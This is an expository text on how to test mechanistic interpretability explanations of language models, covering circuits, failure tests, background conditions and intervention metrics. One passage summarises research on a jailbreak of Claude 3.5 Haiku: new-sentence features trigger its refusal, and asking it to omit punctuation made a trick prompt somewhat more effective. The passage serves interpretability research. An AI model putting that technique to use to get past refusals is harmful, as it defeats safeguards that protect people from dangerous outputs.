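On DoubleIO prompts, the network's average logit difference makes Mary about eight times as probable as John. Nainani and colleagues describe this as preferring the right name about 89% of the time. The 89% is the average logit difference converted into a probability, not the share of prompts on which the network preferred Mary.

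The threshold suggested for the prediction sheet is a lead below 1.78. By that threshold, the account passes on Wang and colleagues' prompts and fails on Nainani and colleagues' DoubleIO prompts. The account predicts the direction of the change but not its size, so it doesn't explain why "Mary had a good day" should do more damage than "Mary was happy".

TripleIO prompts also test the counting account, on which the model favours whichever name occurs less often. John occurs twice and Mary three times, so the model should favour John, but it still favours Mary. The subject and recency accounts both predict that Mary keeps her full lead, because John is still the subject of the last clause and the most recent name, but her lead shrinks by about two thirds. The network seems to combine a signal about repetition with something else.

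### How the isolated circuit finds the answer

The middle row of the table is stranger because the circuit on its own solves these prompts almost perfectly, and does better than the full network, even though the algorithm it is supposed to carry out can't solve them.

Nainani and colleagues traced this to the procedure for running a circuit alone. They call the effect *S2 Hacking*, after the label S2 for the second mention of the subject, John. It works as follows:

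1. In the original prompts, John is the only repeated name. The search for the circuit therefore found that, among the words of the prompt, only the second "John" had an important path through the heads that detect repeats. The circuit includes that path and leaves out the corresponding paths from other words.
2. To run the circuit alone, the researcher replaces everything outside it with averages, including those other paths.
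3. A DoubleIO prompt contains a second "Mary". In the full network, the heads that detect repeats respond to her too. In the isolated circuit, an average has replaced that signal.
4. The S-inhibition heads, which steer attention away from a name, therefore receive a usable signal only about John.
5. The name mover heads turn away from John and copy "Mary" to the output.

The researchers had chosen which paths to keep using prompts in which the second "John" was always the wrong answer. Keeping only that path amounts to telling the circuit which name to avoid. (Interventions can manufacture results in other ways too.)

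The attention patterns support this explanation. Head 3.0 (layer 3, head 0) is a duplicate token head. In the full network it responds about equally to the two repeated names, but in the isolated circuit it responds much more strongly to John. Two induction heads, 5.5 and 5.9, show the same change. S-inhibition head 8.6 splits its attention roughly evenly between the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full network, but in the circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John" as to "Mary". Most other heads in the circuit behave almost as they do on the original prompts.

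These measurements also suggest how the full network keeps part of Mary's lead. With every path intact, the other three S-inhibition heads still attend more to the second "John" than to the second "Mary". Nobody has shown why, but John is also the subject of the last clause and the nearest name, so these heads may be using a cue that the repetition account leaves out.

Both the network and a new circuit that Nainani and colleagues found for DoubleIO do better when Mary comes first in the prompt. Nainani and colleagues attribute this to head 2.2, a previous token head that attends mostly to whichever name appears first. This seems to conflict with the published circuit, where such heads help to mark a name as repeated, so a stronger mark on Mary should make the network less likely to predict her name. They left a detailed study of how the network chooses between two repeated names to later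 work.

### What the new circuits share with the old one

Nainani and colleagues then used the same path patching method that had produced the original circuit to look for the circuits the network uses on the new prompts. The DoubleIO circuit has the same 26 heads and all 110 of the original connections, plus 10 more that start from the second "Mary". The TripleIO circuit adds another 10 from the third "Mary". The original connections therefore make up 92% of the DoubleIO circuit (110 of 120) and 85% of the TripleIO circuit (110 of 130).

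This is good evidence that the network uses much the same parts for all three kinds of prompt. A fresh search over every head found no new name movers or S-inhibition heads. It is less surprising that all the old connections were reused, since Nainani and colleagues started from the original circuit and tried adding paths to it.

The original account can be substantially wrong about the new prompts even when the overlap is high, because the percentage counts all connections equally. The 10 extra connections in the DoubleIO circuit carry the signal that works against the correct answer, and adding them lowers the circuit's logit difference from 2.722 to 1.621. An account without them gives the wrong reason for the network's success.

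The new DoubleIO circuit is also only slightly closer to the network than the old one. The old circuit overshot the network's lead by 0.60, and the new one falls short by 0.50, which gives a faithfulness of 0.765. The evidence for the added connections is much stronger on TripleIO prompts, where an overshoot of 1.95 becomes a shortfall of 0.25.

The list of heads still holds after this test, but the three-step algorithm needs revision. In a better version, the network would mark every repeated name and then weigh the marks against each other. That version can't predict the network's lead on a new prompt until someone states how the network weighs the marks.

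### Wrong answers with different causes

A wrong answer can have different causes. In factual recall, for example, Vilas and colleagues distinguish facts the model never learned from facts it failed to retrieve. Averaging activations over both kinds of failure may give a result that describes neither.

Before looking inside the model, it is best to separate facts it never learned from facts it learned but failed to retrieve. A simple way to start is to ask for the same fact in several wordings. If the model answers any of them correctly more often than guessing would explain, it has learned the fact, and its failures on the other wordings are retrieval failures. If it never answers correctly, it may still have learned the fact, because a wording that nobody tried might have worked. Only someone who controls the training data can be sure that the fact was absent from it.

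In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a fault that fits neither heading. They wanted to know why the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes invents facts and at other times says that it doesn't know. The model answered "Basketball" when they asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologised and declined to answer when they asked about Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to it. They re-expressed the model's activations as features and traced how the features influenced one another.

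On this account, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks a question. Features for familiar people and topics suppress that group, which allows the model to answer. An unfamiliar name leaves the group active, so the model declines.

This implies that the model may guess when it recognises a name but lacks the requested fact, because recognition may suppress the refusal anyway. The researchers found a case that fits. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write, but it declined when asked for one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. The familiarity features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and inactive for Batson. Suppressing them strongly in the Karpathy prompt eventually made the model decline, and activating them in the Batson prompt made it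 invent a paper.

The researchers checked the internal cause carefully, but they used only a handful of prompts and explained a hallucination they had already seen. A stricter test would measure the familiarity features for several hundred names and use those values alone to predict which prompts will produce an invented paper. These predictions would require an activation threshold, since even weak activation was apparently enough to cause the hallucination in Karpathy's case.

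The results of some of their interventions also conflicted with the account. Activating the features for unknown names did not make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. Other interventions worked only at strengths well above the features' natural values, which the researchers took as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

The basic idea does have independent support. *Do I Know This Entity* (Ferrando et al.) used sparse autoencoders to find directions in a model's activations that separate known entities from unknown ones. Changing the activations along these directions could make a chat model refuse questions about known entities or invent attributes for unknown ones. The paper also found that the directions disrupt later attention heads that normally carry an entity's attributes to the end of the prompt, so the signal may affect recall as well as whether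 the model attempts an answer.

### Arithmetic by heuristics

Arithmetic suits failure tests because a wrong number is more informative than a refusal. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". It concluded that the models rely on many neurons that each apply a rough rule, rather than on a general procedure like column subtraction. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Added together, the effects of many such rules usually give the right answer the highest logit.

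In Llama3-8B, the main model Nikankin and colleagues studied, the circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 over the four basic operations. About 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough for high faithfulness, and the researchers matched 91% of these neurons to a type of rule they had defined. When they removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the prompts it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, while accuracy on other prompts fell less.

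They then used the account to test two explanations of the model's mistakes, comparing 50 prompts that the model answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The first explanation was that too few rules apply to the prompts it gets wrong. This failed, since those prompts had more applicable neurons on average. The second was that enough rules apply, but their neurons fail to respond or contribute too little to the right answer. This received some support, because the neurons' total contribution to the right answer was slightly higher when the model was correct.

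That is weak evidence for the account, because low support for the right answer mostly restates that the model got it wrong, and the difference was small. The measure also leaves out support for the number the model chose. A stricter test would be to predict which wrong number the model gives. If the model adds up rough rules, its mistakes should tend to be numbers that satisfy most of the same rules as the right answer.

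Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) examined wrong answers in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They proposed a rival account of addition, the Clock algorithm, in which the model places each number on several circles and adds by rotating around them. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and a straight-line component also tracks the size of the number. One of the models they studied, GPT-J, which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied, correctly answered 80.5% of sums of two numbers below 100. Of its wrong answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high.

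Kantamneni and Tegmark considered whether the model fails to carry, as when someone adds 27 and 38 and gets 55, or computes the sum correctly but makes an error when converting the result to logits. If the model failed to carry, answers that are 10 too low should occur mainly when the last digits add up to 10 or more. They found no statistically significant tendency of this kind, so they turned to the conversion to logits.

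There they found that the logits for possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers 10 away from the right answer also get high logits. This may be because adding 10 to a number brings it back to the same place on the circles of 2, 5 and 10, so only the circle of 100 and the straight line separate the two numbers. The logits also tend to be higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why answers 10 too low are more common than answers 10 too high.

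This goes further than comparing 50 right and 50 wrong answers, because it connects a particular mistake to a particular stage. But Kantamneni and Tegmark say that their test falsified the carrying explanation, and finding no significant effect is weaker evidence than that. Their error analysis was also post hoc, and it covered only the errors in which the model gave a number, little more than half of the total.

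The errors also fit more than one account of addition. Neurons that each favour answers with a certain last digit would make answers that are off by 10 more likely too. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the Clock algorithm may be one of several methods that models use together, and their evidence for it is weaker in Llama3.1-8B than in GPT-J.

### Predicting a failure before seeing it

The Anthropic researchers came closer to the full procedure with another behaviour of Claude 3.5 Haiku. A trick prompt led the model to begin answering a dangerous request, but it refused after one sentence. Their analysis suggested that features marking the start of a new sentence help to trigger the refusal. They predicted that the model would refuse later if it wrote without punctuation. When they told it to leave punctuation out, the trick became somewhat more effective.

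For the internal check, the researchers set the new-sentence features to zero. When they held the attention patterns fixed, the model still refused, but in different words. When they let the attention patterns change, it kept complying. Their prediction had come true, but the features seem to matter mainly through their effect on attention, which the researchers' diagrams did not trace.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* argues that researchers should make such predictions routinely. They would study a model's internal behaviour on ordinary inputs, predict which other inputs are likely to make it fail, and test those before releasing the model.

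This is harder for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures* (2026), a case study of agents that hallucinate elements of web pages, notes that most successful mechanistic explanations concern narrow tasks with fixed inputs. An agent's errors can build up over a long series of actions, and the computation behind them may be spread over many components and points in time. Researchers know little about the mechanisms behind agent failures in realistic settings, so they usually have no explanation from which to derive the inputs for step 1.

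## Background-condition tests

A background-condition test checks whether an explanation predicts the effects of changes to a prompt or network that don't stop a behaviour outright. Most changes are of this kind. They make the behaviour stronger or weaker, make it occur earlier or later, or leave it looking the same while different parts of the network produce it.

Strength is the easiest to measure, but the choice of measure affects whether a condition seems to weaken the behaviour or stop it. In the failure test with a second mention of Mary, her average lead over John shrank, so by that measure the behaviour appears weaker. If we count right answers instead, the behaviour appears to have stopped on the prompts where John led.

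Speed is a less meaningful measure in a transformer than in a nerve, because every token passes through the same number of layers whatever the prompt. The nearest equivalent is the layer at which the answer first appears. A change in the route the computation takes is the hardest to notice, because the answer and the network's confidence in it can both stay the same. Detecting it requires an intervention or some other way of examining the network's internals.

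### What an account covers

Vilas and colleagues point out that researchers often don't say which models an account should cover, such as GPT-3, all large language models or all transformers. Researchers usually hope that an account will also hold for other kinds of input, other training settings, larger models and other random seeds, which set a network's starting weights. The published account of how GPT-2 small chooses between two names holds much better under some conditions than others.

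| What varies | What the account implies |
|---|---|
| Wording | The steps should work for any sentence in which one name occurs once and the other twice, though the evidence comes from 15 templates |
| Length, and the position and number of names | No definite curve, because the account doesn't give the range of the heads or their response to extra names |
| Language | The steps don't mention English, but all the evidence is in English |
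| Numerical precision | Rounding the weights slightly should shift the logits a little and change the answer only where the two names nearly tie |
| Training stage and fine-tuning | The list of heads describes the released weights, while the steps might also describe earlier or later versions |
| Model size and random seed | Head numbers mean nothing in another network, so only the steps can carry over |

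None of these gaps weakens the account as a description of one network on one kind of sentence. A claim that the account holds for language models in general also has to address the last two rows of the table, and tests of that claim have to include other networks.

### Predicting a curve

The test varies one background condition over a range, including some values well outside the range used in the original study. Each value needs its own numerical prediction and margin of error.

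Predicting only whether accuracy will rise or fall is a weak test. Almost any account of how a model finds an item in a list implies that a list of twenty is harder than a list of three, so a fall in accuracy does not favour one account over another. How accuracy falls is more informative. One account might predict a steady decline as the list grows, another a sudden drop at a certain length, and a third lower accuracy for items in the middle of the list.

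The prediction sheet for GPT-2 small is missing the repetition account's prediction for the effect of extra words between "John" and "Mary". To make that prediction, a researcher could measure how strongly the duplicate token heads respond at gaps of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 words, then calculate the lead for Mary that each response should produce before measuring the actual lead.

The researcher also has to check, at several points on the curve, whether the same parts still produce the behaviour. The answer depends on the size of the parts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task by taking the 10% of parts with the largest estimated effects. They then measured the share of each circuit made up of parts that appeared in at least half of the circuits for that task. The median share over six tasks and five models was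 88.6% when the parts were attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and 3.9% when they were single neurons.

High reuse of components across conditions doesn't show that the mechanism has stayed the same, because the network may need those components for almost everything. When Li and Subramani removed the heads and blocks in a task's circuit, accuracy on that task fell by only 0.7 percentage points more than when they removed another task's circuit. They also found that two methods of finding circuits gave circuits for the same task with an overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical, while one of the methods gave circuits for *different* tasks with an overlap of 0.56. A comparison across conditions therefore has to use the same method throughout, or a difference between methods could be mistaken for a change in mechanism.

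An average over inputs can hide a change in which mechanism determines the network's answers. For example, one mechanism might determine 90% of answers on short lists and 10% on long ones, while a second does the reverse. Over equal numbers of short and long lists, each mechanism determines half of the answers. A reader who sees only the average would conclude that the network uses both about equally, which is true of neither kind of list. If the network is accurate on both kinds, the reader can't detect this mistake from its answers.

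### Looking up an item in a list

A study of how language models retrieve paired items shows what such a test can uncover. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and asked who loves pie, a model has to connect "pie" with "Ann". Earlier researchers had found strong evidence for a *positional* account, in which the model works out that "pie" is in the second pair and then retrieves that pair's name. But the strongest evidence came from lists of two or three pairs, and the account predicted the models' behaviour less well on lists of seven.

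*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) extended the lists to 20 groups of items. The positional account implies that fetching from the ninth group should work as well as fetching from the first. The paper compared this account with two other ways of finding the answer. In the *lexical* mechanism, the model keeps the word in the question and looks for the group that contains it. In the *reflexive* mechanism, the model has already picked up a pointer to the answer word and follows it.

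On an ordinary prompt all three lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used interchange interventions on pairs of prompts like these:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
| Second prompt | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

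They ran the model on the original prompt but, at the last layer before the model looks up its answer, replaced the last token's activations with those from the second prompt. If those activations carry a position, they point to the second group, and the model should answer "jam". If they carry the word "Ann", it should answer "ale", and if they carry a pointer to "pie", it should answer "pie". If they carry nothing relevant, it should still answer "tea".

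The answer "pie" was ambiguous, because the replaced activations might have contained the word itself instead of a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", which doesn't appear in the original prompt. The model didn't answer "cod" until they made the replacement one layer later, after it had looked up the answer. This is what a pointer would produce, because the original prompt contains no "cod" to retrieve. If the earlier activations had contained the word itself, the model would have answered "cod" both times.

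With 20 groups, the positional curve was U-shaped. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, position almost entirely determined the answer for the first and last groups but accounted for only about 20% of its behaviour in the middle, where the lexical and reflexive mechanisms took over. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the one the positional account predicted, so the model still tracked position approximately.

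Gur-Arieh and colleagues then varied the number of groups from 3 to 20 in two models. The positional mechanism kept working at both ends of the list but became less reliable in the middle as the list grew. They also trained simple classifiers to read a group's position from the model's activations. The classifiers did worse on longer lists, and activations for groups in the middle overlapped considerably, which helps explain why the mechanism was less reliable there.

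Lists with more groups also make longer prompts, so length alone might have caused the decline. To check this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded the shorter lists with sentences that contained nothing to remember, until every prompt was as long as one with 20 groups. The padding changed the results little, whereas if length were the cause, all the padded lists should have produced results like those for 20 groups.

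Length did matter on a larger scale. With 20 groups and up to 500 tokens of filler between them, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one strengthened slightly but became less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, except for the first group. So the number of items determines the mix of mechanisms at the lengths used in the padding test, but not at every length.

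Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models, from 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two of their ten tasks, and tested two of those models on all ten. All nine models showed the same general pattern on the tasks they were given.

### How well the combined account fits

Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote the mixture down as a formula. If the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to groups *i*<sub>P</sub>, *i*<sub>L</sub> and *i*<sub>R</sub>, the score for the item in group *i* is

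$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

The first term is a bell curve centred on the group that the positional mechanism points to, with a width σ that depends on the place in the list. Each of the other terms adds a spike at one group. The weights *w* set the strength of each mechanism, and the lexical and reflexive weights can differ from group to group.

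They fitted the weights and width by running 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of three positions in a list of 20, and averaging the probability the model gave each of the 20 candidate answers. They used 70% of the combinations for fitting and half of the rest for the final test. The score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions, so 1 means a perfect match. The results below are for Gemma 2 2B on prompts about musicians, where each group contains a name, a style of music and an instrument.

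| Account | Answer is the name | Answer is the style | Answer is the instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Positional only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional only, certain of one group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Every group equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

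The combined account averages 0.95, described in the paper's abstract as 95% agreement. This score compares averages over many interventions, so it isn't the share of answers that the account gets right, and it can't show how well the account predicts the response to a single prompt.

The old positional account averages 0.44, worse than assuming that every group is equally likely. This comparison is harsh because the account puts all its probability on one group, and the score penalises misplaced certainty. Allowing the position to be imprecise, by using a bell curve, raises the average to 0.76 without any new mechanism. The further rise to 0.95 is the better measure of what the lexical and reflexive mechanisms add. They add less in Qwen2.5 7B, since the bell curve alone scores between 0.78 and 0.86 on the same task.

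The differences between the columns are stronger evidence for the three mechanisms than the overall score. The lexical mechanism works only if the answer word has received information about the word in the question. Attention only passes information forwards, so this is impossible if the answer came first. The reflexive mechanism should therefore matter most when the answer is the name, which comes first in its group, and the lexical mechanism should matter most when the answer is the instrument, which comes last. Removing the lexical term lowers the score by 0.01 for names and 0.19 for instruments, while removing the reflexive term lowers it by 0.26 for names and 0.02 for instruments.

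By the same reasoning, rewording the sentence as "Jam delights Pete" should make a question about what Pete loves rely on the reflexive mechanism, because the food now comes before the person. Gur-Arieh and colleagues varied the wording and found the same pattern, but the variants they quote all keep the items in the same order. Languages with different word orders would allow a similar test.

The formula fits the curve for 20 groups but doesn't predict the curve for 30. It has 44 adjustable numbers for a list of 20, including a separate lexical and reflexive weight for every group, and none of these weights determines the weights for a 25th group. The test combinations came from lists of the same length as those used for fitting. A researcher could replace the separate weights with a rule based on relative position, fit the rule to lists of 10, and use it to predict the results for lists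 of 20.

### The same steps in different heads

The same question arises when the network itself changes. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed the circuits for four tasks, including the choice between John and Mary, through the training of the Pythia models. Pythia's developers saved 154 versions of each model as it learned from 300 billion tokens.

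In the model with 160 million parameters, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, but the model kept choosing the right name. Successor heads, which raise the score of the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week, changed in a similar way. The main one lost this function near the end of training, just as another head gained it.

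Tigges and colleagues then asked whether the steps had changed along with the heads. At each saved version, they identified the heads playing each role and measured how much of the effect on the next stage came from them. The share stayed above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output and was generally above 50% for the earlier stages. These shares didn't shift sharply when individual heads changed roles, and they were also high in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

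This is fairly good evidence that the same general procedure persisted, but a share of 50% means that other routes could also contribute a lot. The details varied too. The 160-million-parameter model used no duplicate token heads, while the larger ones did. Pythia's counterparts to the negative name movers mostly help by lowering the score of the wrong name, whereas the negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower the score of the right one. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of procedures, and that testing one family of models with a shared design and training set can't establish how general the result is.

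Later studies had mixed results. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that induction heads, which copy an earlier pattern in the text, varied in strength during the training of a 14-million-parameter model but kept their function. Li and Subramani found that in OLMo-2-1B the reuse of components across prompts peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined, so a circuit that describes a task well early in training may describe it less well later. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) confirmed at about a billion parameters that the specific circuits used for induction differ between model families.

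Less is known about fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general model into a product. Tigges and colleagues didn't study it. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, a paper they cite by Prakash and colleagues, reaches the conclusion in its title, but it is a case study of a single task in 7-billion-parameter models.

When the steps persist and the heads change, Hu and colleagues suggest that the explanation may hold at the level of the computation but not of individual components. The list of heads then describes only one version of one network, though it still matters to anyone who wants to intervene. Someone who suppressed head 4.6 to block name copying would have to find a new target after 30 billion tokens, even though the written procedure still described the model. A researcher also cannot assume that the procedure has survived just because the behaviour has. Craver's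 demand for real parts applies to each version, so someone has to find the heads that now carry out each step.

### When to narrow an account and when to reject it

If the mechanism changes under a new condition, what that means for an account depends on what was claimed beforehand. The claim "Language models retrieve paired items by position" is false because it covers long lists, where position fails. The narrower claim "Language models retrieve items by position from lists of two or three pairs" may still be true. But it may be incomplete even for those short lists, since the other two mechanisms could also be present there and have less influence than position.

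Later results have also narrowed the three-mechanism account. All nine models that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested use RoPE in every layer. RoPE encodes each token's position by rotating the vectors that attention compares. Many newer models vary RoPE between layers or omit it from some of them. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) applied the same interventions to 22 models of both kinds, again with 20 groups. The ratio of answers that followed position to answers that followed the lexical or reflexive mechanism was at least 0.59 in all 13 models with uniform RoPE and at most 0.53 in the other nine.

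The models differed in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three networks of 665 million parameters with the same training settings. The ratio was 0.30 with RoPE in every layer. It rose to 0.40 when half the layers could attend only to nearby tokens, and fell to 0.14 when the remaining layers also lost RoPE. Removing position information from those layers therefore caused the shift, and limiting attention did not. (The ratios are low in all three networks partly because this experiment used a single task that favours the lexical mechanism.)

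The same three mechanisms appeared in both groups, which is consistent with the claim that models combine them. But the mix differed between the groups, so it isn't universal, and the fitted weights apply only to models of a similar design. The mix also affects behaviour. The design without RoPE in those layers was better at retrieving several items at once and worse at telling similar items apart, as expected of a model that relies more on content than on position. Larger models may add further mechanisms. *Slot Machines* (2026) suggests that newer frontier models may have developed more sophisticated ways of binding items together.

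Narrowing an account after a bad result is legitimate if the mechanism itself explains the new limit. The positional account passes this test fairly well. The positional signal blurs in the middle of long lists, which explains why the account fails there and predicts that blurring the signal further will make the failure worse. Adding "except when John gives away the keys" to the account of GPT-2 small would also make it fit the evidence, but the proposed steps don't explain the exception, and the exception doesn't help predict which other objects would make the account fail.

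## Intervention tests

In an intervention test, the researcher keeps the prompt fixed and changes an internal state while the network runs. The result is relevant to how the network works in use, even though the change produces behaviour no user will ever see. A mechanistic explanation includes claims about which components depend on which, and these are hard to check by observation because the components tend to vary together on ordinary inputs. For example, whenever GPT-2 small completes a sentence about John and Mary, some attention heads respond to the repeated name while others turn attention away from it. Observation can't settle whether the first group drives the second or both respond to something else, but changing only the first group's output can.

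Millière and Buckner trace this reasoning to Woodward's theory of causation, in which X is a direct cause of Y if some possible change to X would alter Y, or its probability, with everything else held fixed. Biologists create artificial conditions for the same reason, for example by modifying neurons so that light activates them, or by deleting a gene. Wild mice don't have these light-activated neurons, but once light has made a modified neuron fire, the rest of the brain responds through its ordinary connections. A network's later layers also respond to an altered state through their ordinary connections, provided that state isn't too unlike the ones they normally receive.

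### The main interventions

In every intervention below, the researcher changes some activations partway through a run and compares the output with that of an undisturbed run.

| Intervention | The change | What a large effect shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Set a component's output to zero | Later parts need something from the component | Whether they need information about this prompt or a constant they always receive |
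| Mean ablation | Substitute the component's average output over a set of reference prompts | The behaviour depends on something that varies across those prompts | Which of the varying things it depends on |
| Resampling ablation | Substitute the component's output on another prompt | The same as for mean ablation | Whether the damage comes from losing the old information or from receiving the new |
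| Interchange intervention | Substitute the output on a second prompt for which the account predicts a particular new answer | If that answer appears, the component's output can determine it | Whether the network reached that state by the steps in the account |
| Path patching | Substitute the output, but only for chosen later components | The behaviour depends on that connection | What information the connection carries |
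| Adding a direction | Add a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by a chosen strength | A shift of this kind is enough to change the behaviour | Whether the network ever makes that shift itself |

Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results in GPT-2 small, perhaps because later layers rely on a component's average output as a constant. Mean ablation keeps that constant, but it also keeps whatever information the reference prompts share. Averaging over the original prompts would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, so Wang and colleagues used prompts with three different names. They also averaged within each template, because the word at a given position may be a verb in one template and a noun in another.

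Path patching from one head to another takes four steps:

1. Run the network on the original prompt and record what every head writes.
2. Run it on the second prompt and record what the sending head writes.
3. Run the original prompt again, giving the receiving head the sender's new output and holding the other heads between them at their original outputs.
4. Let everything after the receiving head compute normally.

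This separates a direct influence from one that passes through other heads. A researcher could go further and isolate every complete path from input to output. But Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the number of such paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes this impractical.

Adding a direction changes an activation *h* to *h* + α*v*, where *v* is often the difference between the average activations on two kinds of prompt. The strength α can be chosen freely, and a large enough value will change almost any output. The intervention is more informative when *v* comes from the network itself. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) multiplied a head's output by three and added it to that head's own input. One head in GPT-2 medium then contributed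 less to the right answer, which suggests that its output includes a signal that its task is already done.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Few accounts predict the result of every interchange correctly, so researchers report the proportion that they do. Let *x* be the *base* input, which the network processes, and *x′* the *source* input, which supplies the replacement value. Suppose an account has an intermediate variable *V* and claims that activation *a* carries it. As before, *b* stands for the other activations at that stage and *f* for the remaining layers. Over a set *X* of inputs, the *interchange intervention accuracy* is

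$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{x' \in X}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\text{account}\big(x;\, V \leftarrow V(x')\big) = \text{answer}\big(f(a(x'),\, b(x))\big)\Big\}$$

The left side of the equation in braces is the account's output for the base input when *V* is set to the value it has on the source input. The right side is the network's output after the matching interchange. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't. When *X* is large, researchers sample pairs of base and source inputs.

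Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network receives two values, *p* and *q*, each 1 for true and 0 for false, and has to say whether both are true. It computes

$$h_1 = 0.45p + 0.05q, \qquad h_2 = 0.05p + 0.5q$$

and answers "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1 is above zero. That sum is 0.05 when both inputs are true and −0.45 or lower otherwise, so the network is always right. The obvious account is that *h*₁ carries *p*, *h*₂ carries *q*, and the last step combines them.

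An intervention can test the claim about *h*₁ by taking the value of *h*₁ from a source input in which *p* is true and keeping *h*₂ from a base input in which *q* is true. According to the account, the answer should be "true" in all four such cases. The table shows the sum and the network's answer.

| | Base: only *q* true (*h*₂ = 0.50) | Base: both true (*h*₂ = 0.55) |
|---|---|---|
| Source: only *p* true (*h*₁ = 0.45) | −0.05, false | 0.00, false |
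| Source: both true (*h*₁ = 0.50) | 0.00, false | 0.05, true |

The account predicts "true" in four of the 16 pairings, but the network outputs "false" in three of them. In the other 12 pairings, the account predicts "false" and the network outputs "false" too. Interchanges of *h*₂ also produce three mismatches, so the account's predictions match the network's outputs in 26 out of 32 cases, an accuracy of 81.25%.

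This result is worse than it sounds, because a network that always answered "false" would score 75%. The account predicts that the interchange will change the answer in eight of the 32 cases, and the network changes its answer in four of those. A report should therefore give the accuracy on those eight cases separately. In the extreme case where the base and source are the same input, the measure becomes ordinary accuracy, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes. Four of the six mismatches are exact ties at zero, so answering "true" on ties would raise the score to 93.75% without changing the network's behaviour on ordinary inputs.

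A low score may also mean that the researcher looked for the variable in the wrong place. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar network in which each hidden value is a mixture of *p* and *q*. Swapping either value alone gives wrong answers. But if the researcher treats the two values as coordinates and rotates the axes by 20 degrees, one new coordinate equals *p* and the other equals *q*, and every interchange succeeds. The paper introduces a method that learns such rotations, but a more flexible search is also more likely to find a match by accident.

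A perfect score does not prove that the network performs the step in the account. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. Their account included an intermediate variable for whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal", and it scored 100%. But they could split the activations matched to that variable into one part for each word. The network had apparently stored the two words side by side at that point and had not yet computed the relation between them. The two words together determine whether one entails the other, so the interchanges could not distinguish storing the words from computing their relation.

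The measure is also limited to states the network produces on some input. For this reason, *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats agreement on interchanges as a weaker condition than agreement on arbitrary interventions. Mueller and colleagues count each match as one piece of evidence for an account.

### Showing what a part does

Hu and colleagues distinguish a part's causal relevance from its causal role, and cite research on zebra finches as a warning. Briefly silencing one brain region immediately stops a finch from singing, but a finch that permanently loses the region recovers its song. The sudden silencing also disrupts regions downstream, so the immediate effect exaggerates what the silenced region does.

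Combining interventions can reveal more than any one of them. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, both sides of its motor cortex hold activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity returned to its normal course, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Together, these results suggest that each side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

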